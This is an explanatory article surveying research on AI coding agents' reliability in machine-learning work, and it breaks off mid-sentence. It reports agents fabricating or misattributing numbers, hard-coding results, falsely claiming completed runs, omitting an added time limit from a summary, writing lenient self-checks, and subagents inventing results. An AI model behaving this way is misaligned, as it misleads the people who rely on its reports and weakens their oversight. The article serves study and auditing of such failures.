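# How reliable are AI coding agents at machine-learning engineering? Fabricated results, misused data and self-contradiction

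## What does the work involve, and why can errors stay hidden?

An AI coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, then edits files, runs commands and reads their output until it declares the task done. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and memory. Some harnesses also let the agent hand part of the task to a second agent, called a subagent. Each run produces a transcript, which is the full record of messages, commands and tool outputs. It also leaves artifacts, which are files such as code, logs and tables of results.

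Programmers first used these agents to fix bugs and add features. Many now also give them machine-learning engineering, which means preparing data, training a model on it and measuring how well the model does. Often nobody watches the individual steps, and the person who set the task reads only the final report. That is riskier here than in ordinary programming, where a bug fix usually has to pass tests that people wrote beforehand. The result of an experiment is a number, and Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that an accuracy of 0.91 is only "correct" relative to how the data was divided and prepared, the random seed and the metric. The number may look reasonable even when the experiment is faulty.

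### One task from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a classifier, a model that assigns each item to a category, to mark support messages as urgent or not urgent. Staff have labelled 10,000 messages by hand. The company asks an agent to build a better classifier and report the improvement.

Errors can go unnoticed even in the agent's first step, loading the data. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task that asked for the average of a geomagnetic index across three files of hourly measurements. The files had no header row, so the usual Python command for reading a table took the first row of measurements as column names. The merge that followed raised no exception and produced a valid table, but it was 260 times too large.

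The next step is to split the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set (say 8,000 messages). The agent uses the validation set (1,000) to compare versions and pick settings, and sets aside the test set (another 1,000) until the end, so that it can stand in for messages the model hasn't seen. A separate test set is needed because the version that scores best on the validation set probably does so partly by luck, which makes its validation score too high. Duplicate messages can cause a silent error at this step. If a customer sends the same message twice, a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

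Then the agent writes the training code. A common safeguard, early stopping, ends training once the score on held-out data stops improving. Those data should be the validation set. If the script names the test set instead, it runs exactly as before and the test score comes out a little too high. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared clean and faulty versions of the same procedures on a collection of 2,047 public datasets and put the average effect of this slip at 0.008 AUC. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1.)

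Errors can also arise when an agent runs the code. *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, a practitioner's post on the data-science blog Marginally Interesting, describes an agent that added a 30-second time limit to a simulation without being asked. Nine of 20 cases hit the limit, and the agent left this out of its summary. Any average over the other 11 would cover only the cases quick enough to finish.

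The agent now compares its classifier with a baseline, which is the score of the existing model, or of a simple one, under the same conditions. Two choices can bias the comparison. The first is the metric, the rule that turns predictions into a score. Accuracy is the share of right answers, while AUC measures how well the model ranks examples. Roth found that the choice of metric changed the order of the models on 31% of datasets. The second is the random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the model's starting values, so that others can repeat the run. An agent might train the new model with ten seeds, keep the best result, and compare it with a single run of the baseline. This favors the new model even if every line of code is correct. In Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten seeds added 0.045 AUC on average, though the effect had disappeared by 5,000 rows.

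Last, the agent writes the report. It can copy the validation score into the column for test scores, or describe a check that it planned but never ran, and Python raises no error in either case.

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the term silent error for a computation that runs successfully but gives a plausible, wrong output. They audited DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. In another example, an agent asked to set two top-five rankings side by side merged them without specifying how the rows matched, and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows instead of five. Most of the benchmark tasks involve analysis rather than model training, and the agent ran on a single model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash),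 so the proportion may well differ elsewhere. Still, an agent that treats the absence of error messages as success, which is how the blog's author explains the behaviour, would have accepted all 405 wrong results.

### Data leakage, with numbers

Data leakage happens when information from the test set influences training or the choice of model. The test rows then no longer represent unseen data, and the score rises without the model getting better at predicting new cases.

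Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 test messages also occur in the training data. The new classifier has memorised them and gets all 200 right. On the remaining 800 it is right 70% of the time, which makes 560. Its test score is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%, while its accuracy on new messages is 70%. In general, if a share *d* of the test set consists of copies, and the model is right on a fraction *m* of the copies and *a* of everything else, then

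measured accuracy = *d* × *m* + (1 − *d*) × *a*

and the excess over the true figure is *d* × (*m* − *a*), here 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

A six-point error can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the old classifier never trained on any of these messages and gets 72% of them right, with or without the copies. The agent would then report that the new classifier is four points better, when it is actually two points worse on new messages.

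Leaks of this size exist in data that researchers use every day. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for comparing time-series classifiers. In 17 of them, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In the worst, PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series (37%) are copies of training series. A model that classified every copy and 70% of the other test series correctly would score about 81%. When the researchers removed the duplicates from the training data, a standard classifier became less accurate on several datasets. An agent that downloads such a dataset and uses the official split inherits the leak without making any error of its own.

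Measuring the effect doesn't require retraining the model. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) compares a single model's accuracy on test images that have a near-copy in the training set with its accuracy on the others. For the support messages, accuracy would be 100% on those with a near-copy and 70% on the rest, a gap that would be hard to miss if someone made the comparison.

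Some leaks matter much less. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, gives the textbook example of rescaling the training and test data together, which uses information about the test set. Roth found that leaks of that kind changed AUC by at most 0.005, while choosing among model configurations by their test scores added 0.040. The damage from copied rows depended on how readily the model memorises. At the same 10% duplication, a decision tree gained far more than naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method. The perfect recall in the worked example is therefore close to the worst case. Roth's datasets are all tables, and it is an open question whether the ranking holds for images or text.

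### Small errors over many steps

A real task has far more steps than the six above. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, regardless of how the others went, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one run in three contains at least one error.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps an agent can take before its chance of an error-free run falls to a given level, *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At 98% success per step, the chance drops below one half at the 35th step, and at 99% it does so at the 69th. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete.

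The 98% is only an illustration, and independence is a simplification. If each step still has a 98% chance of being correct but errors are not independent, the chance of an error-free run could be anywhere from 60% (if no two errors fall in the same run, so 20 × 2% of runs go wrong) to 98% (if all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs). Evidence suggests that errors depend on what came before. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and told them, turn by turn, which numbers to add to a running total, so the task required no planning. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, although models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by the planted mistakes. The formula also assumes that agents never repair their errors, but they sometimes do.

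Repeated runs are not independent. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined cases where coding agents misread a software issue and found that an agent's five wrong fixes for the same issue were nearly identical. GPT-5 and Llama 4, two models from 2025, also tended to fail this way on the same tasks. Getting the same answer from a second run or a second model is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it seems.

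### Mistake, false report, deception

The agent may have lied, but the company can't conclude that just because a leaked test set raised its result from 70% to 76%. There are four things to distinguish here.

| | In the support-message task | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | The new classifier is no better, and the agent reports this | The report agrees with the records |
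| Undetected mistake | Copies leaked into the test set; the agent reports the 76% that stands in the log | An inspection of the data or code |
| False report | The agent writes that it removed duplicates; the transcript contains no such command | A comparison of the report with the transcript |
| Intent to deceive | The agent wrote that sentence so that the reader would believe something false | Evidence of what the model took to be true and what it was aiming at |

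Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately and a successful one inaccurately. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) base their measure on this distinction between the quality of the work and the truth of the report. They define an overclaim as a statement that the agent did some piece of work when its own transcript shows that it did not, for example that it read a file it never opened. The definition does not depend on whether the result is right or on the agent's intent.

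Yang and colleagues use a broader definition and count a report as unfaithful if it contains even one claim about the agent's work that its records contradict or fail to support. In one of their cases, a mistake became a false report. A user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and announced that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded any database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had changed the code, but it had no grounds for announcing that the change worked.

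Intent is much harder to establish. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, follows the usual definition of lying, in which the speaker believes the statement is false and intends the listener to accept it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that for current models both the belief and the intention are difficult to show and perhaps not even well defined. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. Its owner forms a false belief, but the dog may simply have learned that whining opens doors. A model could likewise have learned that reports of finished work contain sentences like "I removed duplicates".

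*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most studies towards closing this gap. The benchmark gives the agent the relevant facts, such as a tool message that a file does not exist, and tests whether the agent still claims to have downloaded it. Each task comes in a neutral version and one with an added inducement, such as a threat or a reward. If false claims become more frequent under the inducement, ignorance of the facts cannot explain the increase. But a learned response to the wording of threats and rewards could produce the same pattern, so the objection from the dog still applies. The rates in most studies of coding agents are best read as rates of false reports, because those studies cannot establish an intent to deceive.

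### Grading the finished product

Reading thousands of reports by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work against written criteria and returns a label or a score. The judge can catch only errors that are visible in the material it is given. Smyth and colleagues first used a program to identify from the transcript which files' contents had reached the agent. They then gave the judge that list, the agent's final reply and its saved report, and asked whether the agent had claimed a complete review, admitted that its review was incomplete, or not mentioned the gap.

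Without such a list, a judge can only assess whether the report is convincing. Ding and colleagues observe that a fabricated number satisfies a grading scheme that covers only the write-up. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that confident closing language can also sway LLM judges.

Scoring the model itself does not solve the problem. An examiner who reruns the leaky classifier on the same 1,000 test messages will get 76% again, and that figure will still be wrong for new messages. A score also doesn't show how the agent reached it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state but breaks mandatory rules on the way. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on patient-advocacy cases rather than machine learning, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those 921 broke at least one procedural rule, most often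 by acting without a necessary permission.

An outsider needs the records of a run to tell a sound result from a lucky or invented one, and these records are often missing. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces that would let someone match a reported number to the run that produced it.

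## How often do agents report results their experiments did not produce?

Researchers can answer this question only when they have the code and logs behind a report. Studies that had them give figures from 0.4% to 84%, but those two figures measure different things. The 0.4% is a share of individual results from one research system, while the 84% is the share of papers that broke at least one rule.

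### The 80% figure

People often quote an older finding from *MLR-Bench*, that a coding agent produced "fabricated or invalidated results" in roughly 80% of its tasks. Chen, Xiong and colleagues published this benchmark of 201 open-ended machine-learning research tasks in May 2025. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding as the benchmark's main warning. It explains that the agent proposes its own idea and submits a full paper, which language models score on qualities such as clarity, novelty and soundness.

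The 80% includes tasks with either fabricated or invalid results, so it is an upper limit on the share with fabrication. Unlike a fabricated result, an invalid one can come from a real experiment with a fault in it, and the agent may have copied the number correctly. Because the 80% is a share of tasks, it also doesn't show whether one number in a paper was bad or all of them.

Some of the same researchers later checked 30 papers by MLR-Agent, the benchmark's own research agent, number by number. Their paper, *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues), found at least one fabrication in half of them, using a broad definition of fabrication. MLR-Agent ran on o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025 or earlier, so neither figure is strong evidence about current agents.

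### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

Lee and colleagues tested newer models on harder work. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This gave 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. In one, the agent must find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems are exploratory like this one, so the agent must decide which experiment would answer the question instead of just raising a score.

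The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and a specification that lists what must stay fixed, what counts as success, which files to hand in and how to behave. It returns its own paper, the code and the logs, and every number in that paper must trace to a log entry. The agent has internet access and no time limit, and it decides when to stop. The researchers then restart it up to five times so that it can review its work. The 135 submissions (nine agents on 15 problems) took about 14 hours each on average.

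A submission must be honest, complete, and good enough for the scientist who set the problem. The integrity check tests honesty through questions written for each problem, such as whether the results in the paper match the logs. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item passed only if it passed in at least three of the gradings.

No submission met all three conditions, and only one was both honest and complete. On integrity alone, 21 of the 135 passed.

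| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity item | Papers that passed at least 90% of items | Share of all items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
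| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54% |

### Why the papers failed

Lee and colleagues sorted the violations in the 114 failing papers into seven categories, and one paper can fall into several. Most of the examples in the table below come from their separate audit of transcripts, which used different labels, so they illustrate the categories but are not confirmed cases of them. The agents corrected some of these errors before finishing. Three examples are hypothetical.

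| Category | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | Claude Fable 5 gave different settings in its paper from those in its logs |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | GLM-5.3 accepted that its simulation reproduced a theoretical rate; a later run gave 566 where theory predicted 14, and it withdrew the claim |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | GLM-5.3 wrote that all four reference configurations had run while the first was still running; that run later failed |
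| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Hypothetical: the agent stops training when the test score peaks |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | GLM-5.3 described small losses against a control method as ties, and later corrected this |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Hypothetical: the agent reports a baseline score that its own baseline run did not give |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Hypothetical: the agent types a growth rate into the code where a simulation should supply it |

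The two papers with hard-coded results came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Those two agents and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the three whose weights anyone can download, wrote 12 of the 15 papers with misreported baselines. The larger categories include papers from more agents. Numbers that contradict the evidence appear in 12 to 14 of the 15 papers from each of Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but in only five from Opus 5.5, three from GPT-5.6 Sol and none from GPT-6 Astra. Four of Astra's papers failed, but the published counts place at most two of them in any category, so the categories don't explain every failure.

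Hard-coding is the only category in which the result certainly did not come from an experiment. A number that contradicts the logs may be invented, but it may also come from another run or an earlier version of the code. Distinguishing these cases requires re-analysing each claim, preferably with a second judge. So the 84% failure rate is not a fabrication rate, although Lee and colleagues call the failed submissions "not honest".

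One of their cases shows how an agent can falsely claim completion without noticing. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that all runs had finished, but the program took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on that program in later reviews.

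Lee and colleagues call this lenient self-verification, meaning that the agent takes a narrow check as proof of something broader. They found it in 58 of the 64 transcripts they audited. All six exceptions were among the 12 transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol. The audit table contains no transcripts from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the other two agents with passing papers, so it can't show whether they also check their work more strictly.

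### How strict is the integrity check?

A paper fails if it fails any one item, which makes pass rates low even when most of the work is sound. If an agent passed each item 90% of the time, and the items were independent, about 35% of its papers would pass with ten items and 12% with 20. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of all items, but only 27% of its papers passed, which is roughly what one would expect from this calculation.

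The strict pass rule does not explain the results of the six weakest agents, though. When Lee and colleagues also passed papers that met only 90% of their items, the number of passing papers rose from 21 to 31, but all ten additional papers came from the three agents that already had some. The other six still had none, and they failed between a third and nearly half of all items.

The judge's integrity verdicts may also be unreliable. In a test on 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra reached the same overall integrity verdict in all four gradings for 86.5% of them. For about one paper in seven, a single verdict would have depended partly on chance, which is why the researchers combined four gradings. Even consistent verdicts can be wrong. Lee and colleagues had scientists assess papers by three of the agents, and the grading agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper met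 its research goal. But they did not ask the scientists to compare reported numbers with logs, so the integrity verdicts have much weaker human support than the scientific ones.

GPT-6 Astra came first by a wide margin, but it also graded its own papers. Its lead could come from better conduct or from leniency towards work that resembles its own. Leniency is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, but the exact figure of 11 out of 15 deserves some caution.

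Missing records may have added to the failures, because Lee and colleagues define integrity as freedom from both fabrication and unverifiable claims. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate versions of required files, such as training logs for each random seed. An agent that ran an experiment properly but lost the log could therefore fail without fabricating anything, although readers would be no more able to verify its result than a fabricated one.

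### FabScore: checking one number at a time

Chen and colleagues assess each result separately, which avoids the all-or-nothing rule. FabScore uses a coding agent to carry out a four-stage inspection.

1. The inspector extracts the numerical results from the paper's tables and results section, along with the figure labels. Each becomes a separate claim.
2. It reads the code and any existing logs and looks for contradictions. Some claims it can settle here, for instance when a log already contains a different number.
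3. For the remaining claims it runs the relevant code.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts. The claim may be verified, or the inspector may be unable to check it because the code is missing or the evidence is insufficient. The other three verdicts are kinds of fabrication.

Data fabrication means the code uses different input data from what the paper describes. Experiment fabrication means the code follows a different procedure from the one described. Result fabrication means the reported number differs from the one the code produces. If a claim has several of these faults, the inspector records only the earliest in the workflow. An invented number from a wrongly implemented experiment would therefore count as experiment fabrication, which lowers the recorded share of result fabrication.

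An AI-written conference paper reported that a new method improved detection scores by 15–30% on real datasets. Its repository contained no such comparison, and the scores were hard-coded next to a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration". Another paper described its 85.5% success rate as the share of episodes that succeeded, but the script generated the figure by adding random noise to 0.85. In a third paper, the agent reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the figure in its own results file was 2.2.

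Chen and colleagues applied the method to 6,978 claims in 144 papers from three automated research systems and one conference. AI Scientist (2024) ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and started from code templates supplied by people, while MLR-Agent had no templates. FARS (2026) divides the work among several agents. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author, which humans helped produce.

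| Source | Verified | Could not be checked | Data fabrication | Experiment fabrication | Result fabrication | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (30 papers) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent (30) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 13.6% | 34.5% | 2.8% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (27) | 19.8% | 68.5% | 0.2% | 9.1% | 2.4% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (27) | 30.0% | 16.5% | 1.7% | 47.7% | 4.2% | 81% |
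| FARS (30) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |

All columns but the last give shares of claims. Overall, 21.2% of the claims were fabrications in one of the three senses, but this average depends heavily on the mix of papers, since the 27 rejected conference papers account for about half of all the fabrications. The share was 11.7% in the accepted papers and 53.6% in the rejected ones, partly because the inspector couldn't check two thirds of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it could check, 37% were fabrications in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones.

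Some of the claims counted as fabrications were undetected mistakes of the kind described in the previous section. A language model sorted the cases by cause and attributed 24% of the experiment fabrications to a wrong formula or metric and another 3.5% to a bug. But 45% of the experiment fabrications replaced part of the experiment with simulated or hard-coded values, and 65% of the data fabrications used mock data in place of the real data. Those two groups come to about 590 claims, or 8% of the total, which is a better estimate of how often these systems reported results that no experiment of the described kind had produced. This estimate excludes about 180 claims (2.5%) in which the reported value conflicted with the stored logs, because those could be inventions or copying errors.

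Six AI researchers checked the verdicts that two inspectors, Claude Code and Codex, gave on the same 30 papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications Claude Code flagged, a precision of 98.6%, and 270 of the 337 Codex flagged, or 80%. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full analysis because it raised so few false alarms. They did not measure how many fabrications it missed, but it appears to have missed many, since Codex found nearly twice as many genuine cases. Unless the two inspectors divided the papers into claims very differently, the 21.2% figure is probably too low under this definition.

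FARS is the exception, with about five faulty claims among 1,352. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more elaborate division of labour may explain this, but they could not say which models FARS used, so they can't separate the two explanations with their data. FARS shows that an automated system can produce papers whose numbers nearly all match its code, though the conclusions may still be wrong, as with the leaky classifier.

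### Two case studies without misrepresentation

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came to a more favourable view of agents' honesty, though their other findings were discouraging. They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional money for GPUs, and could hand work to subagents. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

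The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well, but they found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing almost impossible to understand.

Kirgis and colleagues also read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved to the repositories. They found no evidence that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to make a conclusion more compelling. The agents tended to do the opposite. In the personas project, the agent gave up its planned headline claim after an early test found no effect. It later ran a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new headline claim too. On its last day it ran a nine-hour test of another new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure. The agent on the other project saw a replication that seemed to reverse its negative finding, but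 it checked the statistics and found an error. The agents also supplied a single script to reproduce all the results.

The researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent discovered all five, and none reached a final draft. The researchers had specifically told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work.

Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, ended similarly. The agent registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

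### What could explain the contrast?

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. All 15 of the model's papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check, and 12 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. If every paper had a 12 in 15 chance of such a contradiction, the chance of two papers without one would be only 4%. Kirgis and colleagues had two main runs, so luck could explain the difference between the studies, but it is not the most likely explanation.

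More importantly, the researchers were looking for different things. Kirgis and colleagues searched for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more attractive. Lee and colleagues checked whether paper, code and logs agreed, whether or not a mismatch made the conclusion more attractive. Only their check would catch an agent that reports one setting and uses another with no benefit to itself. The original authors also criticised the two papers for faults that could count as misleading conclusions under Lee and colleagues' scheme. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no usable signal existed after trying a few without success.

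The thoroughness of the search may matter nearly as much. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed logs from several days of work and acknowledge that such a review involves discretion. A judge that works through a list of specific questions four times is more likely to notice a small discrepancy, but also to object to something harmless. Chen and colleagues' comparison of two inspectors on the same 30 papers suggests how large the effect could be, since the number of confirmed fabrications was nearly twice as high with one inspector as with the other.

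Some of the contrast is probably real, however. Subagents in this study did produce false reports, but the main agent had instructions to distrust such reports and stopped the five that the researchers know about, which could otherwise have ended up in the papers. The agents in *Into the Unknown* also had rules of conduct and repeated chances to review their work, but those reviews often relied on checks that the same agent had written, like the program that counted 41 of 41 runs. Who does the checking may explain the difference more than whether anyone asks for it. Neither study tested this, since neither compared runs with and without a second agent.

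The tasks differed too. Lee and colleagues' agents had to work in physics and chemistry, often with specialised simulation code, and meet a long list of requirements, which creates more opportunities for the paper to differ from the logs. Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked on machine learning and had more freedom to decide what to measure. Pressure to report success seems a weaker explanation, because both studies accepted negative findings. A shortage of resources doesn't explain it either. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had no deadline, and the two main runs by Kirgis and colleagues ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

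Applying the same integrity check to both sets of papers would show how much of the gap comes from differences in measurement. Kirgis and colleagues have released the logs and code for the personas project, so other researchers could already run such a check on one of the two sets.

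## Are the unsupported numbers invented or taken from the wrong experiment?

The integrity verdicts in *Into the Unknown* do not show whether an agent invented an unsupported number or took a real one from another experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's published files to measure how common each is. It estimates that about four in five unsupported numbers exist somewhere in the agent's own files but belong to a different experiment, metric or run, and concludes that unsupported numbers are typically misattributed rather than fabricated. That conclusion is less secure than the estimate, because an invented number can match something in the files by chance.

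### Which items the papers failed

The benchmark's release contains 540 judgments, four for each of the 135 papers, and 450 of them ended in an integrity failure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues combined the four gradings of each paper into verdicts on 2,376 integrity items in total. The papers failed 469 of these items, but the failure rate varied widely depending on what the item checked.

| What the item checks | Failure rate |
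|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent kept to the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| The agent ran what it claims to have run | 26% |
| Baselines are honest | 8% |
| The agent did not report selectively | 5% |
| The code contains no hard-coded results | 1% |
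| The agent did not pass off external code as its own work | 1% |

In typical failures, an agent ran the experiment but described it slightly inaccurately, claiming 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when its logs showed 320, or ten seeds when it had run nine. Agents almost never failed the items that checked for outright cheating, such as hard-coded results.

However, a low failure rate for one group of items doesn't prove that the fault was rare. Alfaqeeh and colleagues list test-set leakage among the rare faults, but Lee and colleagues counted 23 papers, about one in six, whose agents had used held-out data during development. The judge may have recorded some of those violations under other items.

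### Tracing 256 numbers by hand

A failed item also doesn't show where a wrong number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore took 256 numbers from 18 papers and searched for the source of each. The annotators read the passage around each number and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
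| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 211 numbers that were results, 53 lacked support, and 47 of those 53 (89%) had the wrong source. The researchers had deliberately sampled many numbers that their automatic checker had approved, so they reweighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. This lowered the share to 81%, which is the "four in five" figure.

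The wrong-source numbers followed several patterns.

| What the agent reported | Where the value occurs in its files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for its new method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method | The baseline's result |
| An average over three seeds | The result of one seed |
| An error of 0.144 for a control method | The error of a different method |
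| An overhead factor of 1.57 | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Some of the six numbers labelled "not found" came from earlier literature, others look like values that the agent worked out while writing and never saved, and a few have no candidate source. The files alone are not enough to tell whether the agent invented any of them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, also distinguish missing evidence from contradiction. They compared the claims of four research systems with the literature, code and experiments behind them. Their counts add up to 215 problems, of which only 17 were confirmed mismatches. In the other 198 cases, the auditors could not find enough evidence to decide. The auditors worked within a fixed budget, so a longer search might have settled some.

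The labels in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study depend heavily on one person's judgement. The first annotator labelled all 256 numbers, and a second labelled 48 of them. Both belong to the research team. They agreed on 85% of the shared numbers at first, and on 94% after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, a quarter of the labels changed, all to "wrong source". The study may therefore have counted too many numbers as traceable.

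### Could an invented number match by chance?

A match in the files doesn't prove that the agent took its number from there. A long run's files can contain thousands of values, and a number with two or three digits will often match one by chance. The match for the overhead factor of 1.57 is probably a coincidence, since it is hard to see why an agent would copy that factor from a timing line.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often such coincidences happen. They took 1,351 reported numbers and raised each by seven units in its last digit, so 0.4583 would become 0.4590. Although the altered numbers were deliberately wrong, about 88% of them still matched something in the files. The 53 unsupported numbers matched only slightly more often, in 50 cases (94%).

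The difference is larger when bulk data such as long arrays is excluded, since it rarely holds the summary results that papers report. In the remaining files, 48 of the 53 unsupported numbers (91%) had a match, compared with 72% of the altered ones, so some of the unsupported numbers probably do come from other experiments. But the result is also consistent with a third of them being invented. If the invented third matched as often as the altered numbers, and the rest were real values from elsewhere that all matched, the expected share with a match would be 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.72, or 91%. This calculation is rough, and with only 53 numbers the true share of inventions could be far from a third in either direction. Still, it shows that 81% is closer to an upper limit on the share of misattributed numbers than to a measurement of it.

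*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it traces wrong numbers to particular runs. The researchers audited 75 papers by five research systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, by re-running the submitted code and comparing its score with the one in the paper. For AI Scientist-v2, a successor to the AI Scientist of the previous section, seven of 12 scores did not match. Four of the seven came from another run, usually an ablation, which is a side experiment that changes or removes one component. In one paper the agent reported an ablation's score of 25.39, although the solution it submitted had scored 22.79. The language model that wrote the papers had received summaries from every stage of the project and tended to choose the most favourable score, though one of the four scores was worse than the correct one. The other three mismatches came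 from different tuning settings or a different metric, so all seven scores came from real computations.

Agents also invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes papers that reported auxiliary experiments that were never run, although the writing agent had been instructed not to include any such experiments. These reports often appeared in the analysis sections, where a reviewer is less likely to notice them than among the main results. In *YouRA* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 64 of 85 automatic flags (75%) for faked experimental results. The flagged papers came from three research systems outside *Into the Unknown*, and the mix of inventions and misattributions probably varies between systems.

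Alfaqeeh and colleagues left whole numbers out of their sample because most are counts, indices or years, so it could not include false claims like "ten seeds" or "400 epochs". It would also miss an account of an imaginary experiment that contained no decimals or percentages.

### How the provenance checker works

Because many wrong numbers match some other result, an automatic check must identify which result a number belongs to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program for this that uses no language model and always gives the same answer for the same files.

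1. The program extracts the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It stores the words around each number or, for a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It lists every number in the agent's result files together with its label there. It ignores the agent's code, notes and paper, since a number that the agent typed is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
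3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number, and sets aside those from bulk data.
4. It scores how well the words attached to each remaining entry identify the reported result, and keeps the highest score.
5. It repeats the search and the scoring for ten decoys. These are wrong values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below the reported number in its last digit.
6. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and beats the scores of all ten decoys.

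The score in the fourth step is

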